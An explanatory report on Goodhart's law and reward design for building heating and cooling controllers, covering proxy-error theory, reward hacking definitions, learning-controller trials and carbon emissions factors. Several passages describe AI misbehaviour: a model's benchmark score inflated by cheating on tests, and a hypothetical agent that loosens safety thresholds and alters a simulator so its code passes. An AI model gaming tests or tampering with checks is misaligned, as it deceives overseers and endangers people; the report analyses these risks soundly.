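### When choosier means worse

When a proxy has rare, very large errors, selecting more strictly can make the results worse. Take 1,000 of the same homes, but suppose that for ten of them, scattered at random, someone has entered the floor area in the wrong unit, which adds 40 percentage points to the predicted saving. If the council renovates the top 100, it gets all ten of these homes and 90 sensible choices, and the average true saving is about 12.9%. If it renovates only the top ten, it gets only the homes with the wrong floor area, and the average true saving falls to about 10%, the same as if it had chosen homes at random.

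The result would be even worse if the mistakes tended to occur in homes that were already well insulated. If those ten homes could save only 2%, the most selective list would do much worse than a random one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a general theory of such cases. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. What happens to G among the highest values of M depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If goal and error are independent and both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top cases approaches zero as the cutoff for M rises, but extremely slowly.

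When the error has a thicker tail, optimisation can stop helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential tail. Once M passes a certain threshold, raising it further leaves the expected value of G unchanged. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation neither helps nor does harm.

In the strong form, more optimisation does harm. This can happen when the error has a thicker tail than the goal and follows a power law, which makes very large values much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top cases. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ (rho) is the overall correlation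 between measure and goal. This limit is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits do not apply to every proxy. When the retrofit model's errors were normally distributed, its correlation was only 0.6, but selecting the top 1% was still worthwhile. An overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy is safe to optimise, and a buyer would learn more from the model's worst few errors.

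El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi drop. If goal and error are both normal, correlation between them changes the size of the effect but not its nature. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, as with the badly recorded homes that already had insulation. In that case, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold m rises, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how fast the error's tail thins out. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

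Oddly, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this example. The size of the loss therefore depends on which cases have the large errors as well as on the tail. Both papers prove their results for particular families of distributions. We would need meter readings to find out which family a given retrofit model's errors resemble.

### What the formula leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only J of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lower bound. The machine receives its objective once and then keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

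Suppose a building's heating and ventilation share 100 units of electricity. A warmth score of x takes x² units and a fresh-air score of y takes y² units, so each further point takes more electricity than the last. The tenants' wellbeing is x + y, but the controller's objective includes only warmth.

| | Warmth | Fresh air | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Early on | 7.0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
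| Later | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the tenants gain, because the building had been giving up slightly too much warmth for fresh air. Anyone who evaluated the controller at this stage would approve it. After that, each extra point of warmth reduces fresh air by more than a point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. This is because if an omitted attribute were above that bound, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

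The paper's second theorem gives the conditions under which the person is certain to end up worse off, whatever algorithm the machine uses. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The outcome therefore depends on that attribute's lower bound. If a regulation kept the fresh-air score at 7 or more, wellbeing would finish at about 14.1, slightly higher than at the start. With a minimum of 5, it would finish at about 13.7, lower than at the start.

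The model overstates the problem for buildings in one respect. Many buildings waste energy, for instance by heating empty offices, and a controller can remove that waste without taking anything from the occupants. Saving energy conflicts with the occupants' interests only once that waste is gone. Operators can also change the objective along the way, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can prevent the loss under some further assumptions.

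### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that can never mislead an optimiser. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. In words, changing from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

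"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

Their main result is that no such safe simplification exists once the machine can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies with near-maximum proxy scores doesn't help.

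Three heating programmes show why random choice matters:

| Programme | Bill saving (proxy) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true benefit rank the three programmes in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable if the controller can choose only among these three. It becomes hackable if the controller can also mix programmes, for example by picking programme A on 45% of days and C on the rest. This mixture has an average bill saving and true benefit of 4.5 each. Programme B scores higher on the proxy, at 5, but its true benefit is only 1.

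But a competent optimiser would choose A, which also has the highest true reward. The definition is therefore very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy need not cause harm in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than a reference policy. In a building, the reference could be the existing control rules. An operator can at least test whether the new controller does worse than those rules, but could not compare every possible pair of policies.

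### More capable optimisers

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is one of two recent papers arguing that these failures become dangerous as AI systems grow more capable. It argues that, contrary to a common assumption, training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the model cannot represent every solution, the training data are finite and training stops before it finds the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. The paper concludes that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers should limit optimisation because nobody can tell in advance at what point more of it becomes harmful.

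The paper relies on other researchers' theorems about tails and adds no new one. The paper is right that nobody knows how heavy the tail of the error is when the goal is as vague as satisfying human preferences. But an unknown tail could be thin, so treating the strong form as the default is a judgement about risk. That judgement is easier to defend for a general-purpose system than for a heating controller, where people can measure temperature, humidity and energy use and stop optimising when the results get worse.

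Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do prove new results. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine brought them about. Their first theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

Information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance a capable machine has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal fall further below the safety threshold. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least a million times D, which soon becomes impractical. In this model, catastrophe comes from competence, because a machine that acts at random rarely achieves anything terrible.

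The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. The value of a bedroom at 20°C would then give no information about its value at 20.1°C. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value, but still assumes the groups are independent of one another. Similar outcomes in buildings mostly have similar values, so neither theorem fits them well.

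Their third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, gives better expected results than acting without any information. The only condition is a mild one, that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. A crude proxy can therefore remain useful when the optimiser's capability is limited. But the theorem proves only that such a combination exists, and provides no method for choosing the proxy or deciding when to stop optimising.

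The measurement of AI itself shows signs of this problem. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was meant to measure ability, but it also partly reflected the model's tendency to exploit the test. It depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Counting a cheated task as a success rewards the model for satisfying the scoring program, while counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task honestly.

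### A controller with few actions

These arguments can apply even to a heating controller with only a handful of settings, because it can still have many possible policies. A controller that chooses one of five settings every half hour has 5⁴⁸ possible schedules for a single day, which is more than 10³³. Nobody can check them all for a schedule that scores well but makes the flats damp.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies with some real variety, an unhackable proxy exists that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. The electricity bill may not be such a proxy, but if the controller chooses among only three fixed programmes, the operator can check by trying each one and measuring the results.

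A short list also limits regressional disappointment. Suppose the options have the same spread of savings and errors as the homes above. If we choose the option with the highest predicted saving from a list of three, it would be predicted to save 14.2% on average but would actually save 11.5%, a shortfall of 2.7 points. With a list of 1,000, the prediction would average 26.2% and the true saving 15.8%, a shortfall of 10.4 points. The longer list gives a better option on average, but the forecast for that option is much less reliable.

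Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to small controllers with little change. A controller confined to temperatures between 19°C and 21°C can't make a building dangerously cold, but if comfort is missing from its objective, it will tend to stay at 19°C all winter. Limits like those Luo and colleagues set for their cooling plants cap the damage only for the variables people thought to limit, and the controller may still push everything else as far as the equipment allows.

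The catastrophic results are the least relevant here, because a thermostat cannot rewrite the test used to judge it. They would become more relevant if an owner gave a general-purpose coding agent access to the control software, because the agent could change the measurements. In a hypothetical example from Marklund and colleagues, an electricity company's agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages in the example occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

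### Cost in place of illness

A badly chosen proxy can do a great deal of harm even when nothing exploits it cleverly. Hospitals in the United States used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with medical records from a large teaching hospital. At the score that automatically marked patients for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

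The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed a problem. But costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

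The researchers took the result to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed it on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias, measured as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score, by 84%. They had to change what the model predicted, because more accurate predictions of cost would have left the bias in place. A council that ranked homes for insulation by their past heating bills would similarly underestimate the needs of under-heated homes.

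## Writing energy and comfort into a controller's reward

In a heating or cooling controller that learns by trial and error, the reward matters as much as the choice of cost did in the hospital algorithm. Most rewards for buildings add terms for energy, comfort and sometimes the electricity grid. Small decisions about those terms can change the temperature people live and work in. Even a sensible reward can lead to poor control if the training is weak.

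### A learning controller in a test office

In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning), Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) describe a controller they built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It ran the cooling in a 60-square-metre test office with six desks and six heated mannequins in place of staff.

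Every 15 minutes the agent received its observations, which were the time of day, the sunshine, and the temperature and humidity indoors and outdoors. It then chose an action. During the day it could open the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% and set the chilled water to 6.7°C or 10°C, which gives four possible actions. After each one it received a reward:

Reward = −energy − 2.5 × degrees outside the range 21–22.5°C

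Energy here is the electricity, in kWh, that the chiller, pumps and fan used in those 15 minutes. The comfort term applied only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

Nagy, Henze and colleagues (2023), in *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management*, estimate that a learning agent often needs years of data. Calibrating the model for predictive control, by contrast, takes days or weeks. Guo and colleagues therefore trained their agent in a simulator they had calibrated with measurements from the test office. They trained it on four days of weather with a wide range of temperatures, and the total reward levelled off after 400 to 500 runs. Then they connected the agent to the real equipment, with a safety program to override it if the room became much too warm.

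The agent ran for nine days in 2023 and a set of fixed rules ran for 22. Guo and colleagues estimate a saving of 16.8% on mild days, after adjusting for outdoor temperature. The agent saved energy mainly by opening the damper and cooling the room with outdoor air, which also let it run the chilled water warmer. The fixed rules kept the damper at 20% all day, even when the air outside was cool. A rule that opened the damper in cool weather would probably have achieved some of the same saving.

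Only two of the agent's nine days were hot. On a hot day, the agent kept the chilled water too warm, the room overheated, and the safety program had to lower the water temperature an hour later. The researchers could not determine why, but they suspect the training included too few hot conditions. The reward already penalised overheating heavily, so a higher comfort weight might not have helped.

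### How much a degree is worth

Most rewards for building control are weighted sums:

Reward = −(a × energy + b × discomfort + c × grid stress)

Grid stress might mean electricity used at expensive hours, or sudden changes in demand. In the Berkeley reward, one degree outside the comfort range for 15 minutes counts as much as using 2.5 kWh. The equipment rarely used more than 0.25 kWh in that time, so the researchers meant comfort to outweigh energy by about ten to one.

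A small example shows what the comfort weight does. Suppose a house with a heat pump needs an extra 0.1 kWh of electricity an hour for each degree of warmth. The occupants want 21°C, and the controller may choose any temperature from 16°C upwards. If discomfort is the square of the distance from 21°C, the controller looks for the temperature T that gives the lowest value of

0.1 × T + b × (21 − T)²

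The best temperature is 21 − 0.05/b, as long as this is at least 16°C. The table compares the squared-distance comfort term with two others that grow in proportion to the distance.

| Comfort weight b | Squared distance from 21°C | Plain distance from 21°C | Plain distance below 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.0°C | 16°C | 16°C |
| 0.025 | 19.0°C | 16°C | 16°C |
| 0.05 | 20.0°C | 16°C | 16°C |
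| 0.12 | 20.6°C | 21°C | 20°C |

With a squared term, raising the weight b warms the house gradually. With a plain distance, each degree of cold adds the same penalty, so the controller provides either all the warmth or none of it. It switches to full warmth when b passes 0.1, the energy needed for each degree. This matters in a cold snap, when a heat pump becomes less efficient. If each degree then takes 0.15 kWh, a controller with a squared term and a weight of 0.12 lowers the house only to 20.4°C. With a plain distance and the same weight, which had worked well all autumn, the controller lets the house fall to 16°C.

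Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, varied the comfort weight in a simulated office and a simulated data centre. They used Sinergym, an open-source tool that connects learning agents to the building simulator EnergyPlus. Their reward combined power use with the number of degrees by which the temperature fell outside a set band, and they trained agents with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight on comfort. Comfort improved most when the weight rose from 25% to 50%. In two of the six combinations of building and climate, the agent with 100% did slightly worse than the one with 75%, apparently because it had reached the limit of what it could achieve. Better comfort required almost no extra power in the office in a cool climate, but it increased power use in the data centre.

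Whether a 50% weight balances energy and comfort evenly depends on two further constants that convert watts and degrees into comparable numbers. Manjavacas and colleagues chose those constants by trial, and a different choice would have changed the real trade-off even with the weight still at 50%. Their paper also uses the weight ω in two opposite ways. In the reward formula, ω multiplies power use, but in the description of the weight tests, ω = 1 means comfort alone. An engineer who copied the formula and set ω to 0.75 to favour comfort would train a controller that favours saving energy.

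The weight can also change with the weather. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, wanted comfort to count for more in extreme conditions and energy for more in mild ones. For summer, they give the comfort weight as

α = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 17.5))

where d is the gap between the outdoor temperature and a reference, which is 22.5°C during the day. The energy term gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. According to the text, α increases as the weather gets hotter. In the printed formula it is above 0.99 at 35°C, but drops to 0.5 at 40°C and to about 0.12 at 42°C. If the software matches the formula, comfort would count for least in a severe heatwave. The cooling test could hardly have revealed this, because it simulated two October weeks near Denver. Wang and colleagues report that in a simulated house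 their controller beat a rule-based one and did about as well as predictive control.

### What a comfort term leaves out

The simplest comfort term is the distance from a set temperature. If the target is 21°C, it penalises 20°C and 22°C equally, so the controller may use energy correcting temperatures that nobody minds. Designers sometimes cap the term. One version scores comfort as 1 at 21°C, falling to 0 at five degrees away and staying at 0 beyond that. A room at 10°C then scores the same as one at 16°C, so the controller gains nothing by keeping a 16°C room from getting colder.

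Penalising only temperatures outside a band avoids needless corrections inside it. But it also encourages the controller to stay at whichever edge of the band uses the least energy. In the Sinergym data centre, TD3, one of the three learning methods, scored better than the rule-based controller in all three climates by letting the temperature rise close to the upper limit of 27°C. It crossed the limit often, though by less than 0.7°C in the hot climate. An evaluator who counts the share of time outside the band would therefore judge TD3 more harshly than one who measures how many degrees it went over.

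BOPTEST, a set of twelve simulated buildings with standard scores for comparing controllers, measures discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the comfort band multiplied by hours. Two degrees too cold for three hours therefore counts the same as six degrees too cold for one hour, though most people would find the second much worse. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work that used BOPTEST's own scores as the reward, because those scores use details of the test buildings that may not be available elsewhere. Using them as the reward also means that the controller is trained and evaluated on the same measure.

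The third option is predicted mean vote (PMV), an index that the researcher Povl Ole Fanger published in 1970 and that later became an international standard, ISO 7730. It estimates how a large group of people would on average rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The formula needs six inputs:

- air temperature
- mean radiant temperature, which reflects how warm the surrounding surfaces are
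- air speed
- humidity
- metabolic rate, meaning how much heat the body produces
- clothing insulation

Including the second input addresses Pender's objection to judging comfort by air temperature. Building sensors rarely measure the last two inputs, which concern the people in the room. In a room at 22°C with 60% humidity and almost still air, the standard formula gives −0.75 for a seated person in summer clothes, about +0.15 for the same person in winter clothes, and about +0.05 for someone in summer clothes who moves around a little.

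Controllers usually have to assume these values. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) assumes a metabolic rate slightly above that of a person at rest, summer clothes from June to September and winter clothes in every other month. The score of that room would therefore fall from +0.15 to −0.75 between 31 May and 1 June, although nothing in it had changed. An agent would respond by warming the room at the start of summer. The assumptions fit older or ill people particularly badly, because such people may sit still all day and need more warmth. PMV is also an average, so a score of zero does not mean that everyone is comfortable.

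None of the three terms depends on whether anyone is in the room. Designers usually rely on the time of day instead. The Berkeley reward has no comfort term at night, and BOPTEST, as Wang and colleagues describe it, widens the acceptable range from 21–24°C to 15–30°C between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m. These hours suit an office, except for anyone working late. But Wang and colleagues also apply them to a simulated house for a family of five, and so treat it as unoccupied on winter evenings and nights. An occupancy sensor would help in both cases, if it can also detect people who are asleep.

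The reward also leaves out air quality. In the Berkeley test, the researchers released 112 litres of carbon dioxide an hour to imitate six people breathing. On mild days, concentrations were lower with the agent than with the rules, but only because opening the damper happened to save energy. On hot days, fresh air adds to the cooling load, so the same reward favours as little of it as possible. The minimum damper opening of 20%, which the engineers set separately, protects the occupants on such days. PMV would not have changed this, because none of its six inputs describes how clean the air is.

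### The PIRS experiment

In a study of physics-informed reward shaping (PIRS), Zaregarizi and Yavari tested whether PMV makes a better comfort term. They used CityLearn, a simulator for groups of buildings, where a single agent managed five homes, each with an air conditioner and a battery. They trained an agent five times on each of four rewards, with different random seeds (starting points for the random choices). Each run had 50,000 hourly steps, or about 5.7 simulated years.

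The results below are averages over the five runs, relative to CityLearn's built-in rules. Lower is better in every column. Ramping measures how sharply demand rises and falls from hour to hour.

| Reward | Weights (energy, comfort, grid) | Electricity | Cost | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy only | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
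| Distance from 21°C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| Manual band | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| PMV | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

Zaregarizi and Yavari conclude that rewards grounded in physics produce smoother demand than other rewards, but the table gives little support for this. The manual band is no more grounded in physics than the distance from 21°C, yet it did better than PMV in every column. The two rewards that performed worst also gave less weight to the grid, or none. PMV had twice the grid weight of the 21°C reward, which alone may explain its smoother demand.

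Only the manual and PMV rewards had the same weights. The paper says their costs match within one standard deviation, but they differ by 0.038, which is slightly more than either standard deviation.

A more basic problem is that the simulator did not provide indoor temperatures, so the researchers used outdoor temperature in all the comfort terms. They acknowledge that this distorts PMV in summer and winter, but argue that the comparison remains fair because every reward used the same substitute. However, the agent cannot affect the outdoor temperature. If the other inputs were also beyond its control, as they seem to have been, the comfort term added the same amount to the reward whatever the agent did. The agent could not learn to keep a room comfortable from such a term, though the term could still disturb its training. The paper also reports no measure of comfort, so the experiment can't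 show which reward would have kept people more comfortable.

The energy-only result is evidence of weak training at least as much as of a narrow objective backfiring. That agent was rewarded only for saving electricity, yet it used 20% more than the rules, and more than two agents that also had other goals. A well-trained agent should not do worse on its own objective than agents with divided aims. Zaregarizi and Yavari acknowledge that all four agents cost more to run than the rules, and they describe 50,000 steps as an early stage of learning.

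Longer training may not be enough to beat good rules. Manjavacas and colleagues trained their agents for 20 simulated years, until the results levelled off, and still none matched the rules' average reward in the office. One difficulty was that the agent adapted slowly when the comfort band shifted in June and October. Nagy and colleagues cite a simulation study of a medium-sized office in which rules from a published industry guideline did as well as learning and optimisation when the objective was energy use. They recommend reserving reinforcement learning for problems where planning ahead helps, for example when prices or occupancy will change later in the day.

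The learning method can matter as much as the reward. In a second study, run entirely in simulation, Guo and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with the same reward, which now also penalised high humidity. One agent had to choose among 48 fixed combinations of settings, while the other could choose any value within a range. Over a simulated August, the first used 74% more energy than the second and still controlled temperature and humidity less well. Someone who saw only the first agent's results might have blamed the reward rather than the learning method.

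Developers can also ask a large language model to write the reward. Zaregarizi and Yavari say that such rewards are quick to produce but are not guaranteed to meet comfort standards, and that their experiment demonstrates this. However, they do not say that a language model wrote any of the four rewards in the experiment, so it does not test their claim. The concern is still reasonable. A reward from a language model is usually a short piece of code, and an engineer can check how it handles empty rooms and fresh air, and whether its units match, just as they would check a colleague's code.

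The number of candidate rewards could be a greater risk. If a model writes 200 rewards and a developer keeps the one whose agent does best in a simulator, part of that agent's lead will probably come from errors in the simulator, for the same reason that the most promising retrofits tend to disappoint. A fair test would train agents in the same way on hand-written and machine-written rewards, then compare them on energy and comfort measures fixed in advance.

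### DeepMind's controller in two working sites

In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, which saved about 9% and 13% of energy, the reward covered only energy use, and limits protected comfort. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and the resulting conditions over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded any combination that seemed likely to break a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It treated predictions more cautiously when the networks disagreed. In about 5% of cases it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result.

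The early predictions were accurate but of little use for control. The old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions, so a network trained on past records could predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load while ignoring the settings. The engineers then tested the networks on known relationships, for example that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. They chose the networks that did best on these tests, even when their ordinary prediction error was higher.

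To measure the savings, the team let the new controller and the old rules run the plant on alternate days. They left out the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This is much better than comparing one year's bill with the next, although in a heavy building the effects of the previous day may last longer than two hours.

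The controller did best in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity and there were more ways to run it. The savings would probably have been smaller in a trial confined to the hottest weeks. But the engineers had tuned the old rules before the trial, and they expect larger savings at a typical plant where nobody has tuned the rules.

The later evidence is weaker than the attention this work received might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for commercial cooling on the same two sites, and describes them as live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have been a form of predictive control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does call the data-centre system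 reinforcement learning. It also describes a project by the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, to control cooling at network sites where cooling equipment uses about 40% of the energy. The project's agents trained in a simulation calibrated with real energy data. The Berkeley test covered one room for nine days.

### Sensor faults and false success

Luo and colleagues also found that their controller had learned to work around a faulty sensor. One constraint required the chilled water to stay at or below 7.2°C at the plant's master sensor. A sensor inside a chiller read 1.1°C higher, although the two sensors measured water at nearby points. The controller learned to set the chiller to 8.3°C, which produced a reading of 7.2°C at the master sensor and saved energy.

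The team counts this as an improvement, and it is one if the master sensor is accurate. But suppose the chiller's sensor is right and the master sensor reads 1.1°C too low. The water is then at 8.3°C, which breaks the limit, while the record shows that the plant complied. The controller's settings, readings and energy savings would be the same in both cases. The engineers could detect the mismatch by comparing the sensors when only one chiller was running, but they would need an independent measurement to find out which sensor is wrong.

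If a home thermostat reads two degrees too high, a controller that holds the reading at 20°C keeps the room at 18°C. In the example house this saves 0.2 kWh an hour, and the log records no discomfort. An ordinary thermostat with the same error would also leave the room too cold. A learning controller could do more damage if one of its actions affected the error, for instance by blowing warm air at the sensor while the rest of the room stayed cold. That would be reward hacking, since the score would rise while the occupants got colder, but for now this case is hypothetical.

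A controller could hide a sensor fault to protect its score, as in some trade-press scenarios, only if it had a way to alter fault reports or records. The controllers in the Berkeley test and the DeepMind trials could change only equipment settings, and in both cases engineers had set up other software to take over if conditions went too far wrong. A system with write access to the building's alarms and data would deserve more suspicion.

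The failures these studies document are more ordinary. The Berkeley agent lost reward as it let the room overheat, and the energy-only agent in PIRS did badly on its own objective, so neither was exploiting its reward. The Sinergym data-centre agent comes closer, because it earned a higher reward than the rule-based controller while letting the temperature cross the limit more often. But it crossed the limit by only a fraction of a degree, in a simulator, and under the trade-off between power and comfort that its designers had chosen.

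## Converting energy use into carbon emissions

The controllers in the Berkeley and DeepMind trials were designed to save kilowatt-hours, which a meter records. No meter in a building can record the carbon dioxide from its electricity, because the emissions come from power stations that supply everyone on the grid. To minimise carbon, a controller needs an emissions factor, which is an estimate of the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Analysts calculate this factor in three main ways, and which of two hours has the lower factor can depend on the method.

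### Three emissions factors

The average emissions factor is a grid's total emissions in some period divided by the electricity it generated in that period. *LiteCast* (2025), a paper on forecasting this figure, describes it as a weighted average over all the generators that meet demand. Many grid operators publish how much electricity each type of plant generates, so an analyst can multiply each amount by that type's typical emissions per unit of electricity and add up the results to estimate total emissions.

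The short-run marginal emissions factor is the change in grid emissions from using one more or one fewer kWh, given the power stations that already exist. It depends on which power station changes its output. A nuclear power station at full output can't produce more, so a gas power station usually burns a little more fuel. But if operators have switched off some wind turbines because there was too much wind power, they may be able to switch one back on, and the extra kWh then causes almost no emissions.

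Nobody can observe this factor directly, because it compares what the grid did with what it would have done with slightly different demand, and each hour happens only once. Analysts can estimate it from how emissions changed in the past when generation changed. If emissions typically rose by 400 tonnes when generation rose by 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), the factor is 0.40 kg per kWh. They can also simulate the grid with and without the extra demand and compare the results. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), a study of delaying computing work to cleaner hours, explains why it is hard to identify which plant responds to a change in demand. Suppliers react to prices, weather forecasts and demand in neighbouring regions, and no central body decides who will react, so the available methods give only probabilities.

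The long-run marginal emissions factor applies when a change in demand lasts long enough to affect which power stations companies build or close. Analysts usually estimate it with a planning model that covers decades, again run with and without the extra demand. A simpler method combines two figures:

Factor = w × operating margin + (1 − w) × build margin

The operating margin is the emissions factor of the existing plants that respond to a change in demand, and the build margin is that of the new plants that extra demand brings onto the grid. The choice of w, the weight on the operating margin, can change the combined factor a great deal. If the margins are 0.40 and 0.05 kg per kWh, a weight of one half gives about 0.23 and a weight of one quarter gives about 0.14. Slides by GHG Protocol, which publishes the most widely used rules for corporate carbon accounts, list the choice of w as a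 matter for discussion.

### Two hours in opposite orders

Suppose a building can use 100 kWh in either of two hours, with these factors in kg per kWh:

| | Hour A | Hour B |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Short-run marginal factor | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A controller moves the 100 kWh from hour B to hour A. The two factors give these changes in emissions:

By the average: 100 × (0.15 − 0.25) = −10 kg

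By the marginal: 100 × (0.40 − 0.10) = +30 kg

Such a pair of hours is possible on a real grid. In hour A, gas plants that emit 0.40 kg per kWh might supply three eighths of the electricity, while wind and nuclear plants supply the rest at full output. The average is then 0.15 kg per kWh, but any extra electricity must come from gas. In hour B, coal plants that emit 1 kg per kWh might supply a quarter of the electricity, because they are too slow to switch off for a few hours. The average is then 0.25 kg per kWh, but wind power that would otherwise be wasted meets nine tenths of any extra demand, and coal meets the other tenth.

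If the factors are right, the marginal result is the true one and the move adds 30 kg. The average still produces accounts that add up, but it gives the extra emissions to other people. Suppose total demand was 10,000 kWh in each hour before the move:

| Emissions over both hours (kg) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | 25.0 | 15.2 | −9.8 |
| Everyone else | 3,975.0 | 4,014.8 | +39.8 |
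| Whole grid | 4,000.0 | 4,030.0 | +30.0 |

The building's reported emissions fall by almost 10 kg because it now uses electricity in an hour when the grid's carbon intensity is lower. Its neighbours' reported emissions rise by almost 40 kg, even though they changed nothing.

### Which factor the optimiser should receive

The example strongly supports giving a short-run marginal signal to software that decides when to heat a tank tomorrow. The software's decision won't change which power stations exist, so its effect on emissions depends on how those stations respond. WattTime's *Is battery energy storage (finally) living up to its promise* (2024) makes this case for batteries, with evidence from California and Texas. Researchers less committed to marginal signals accept the principle. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) says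 that people prefer the marginal factor for measuring the effect of moving demand, although it can only be estimated, while the average can be measured.

Estimates of the marginal factor are hard to check and to predict. The scientific workflows study compared 20 and 27 January 2023, the same weekday a week apart, and found that the average factor followed a similar pattern on both days but the marginal factor differed greatly. A controller that picks the lowest of 48 uncertain half-hourly forecasts will also tend to pick a half hour whose marginal factor has been underestimated. In 2021, *Let's Wait Awhile* judged marginal data too uncertain for managing demand, and noted that Google's own scheduling system used the average. The average is easy to measure, but it is still the wrong number to use if it leads the controller to choose hour A.

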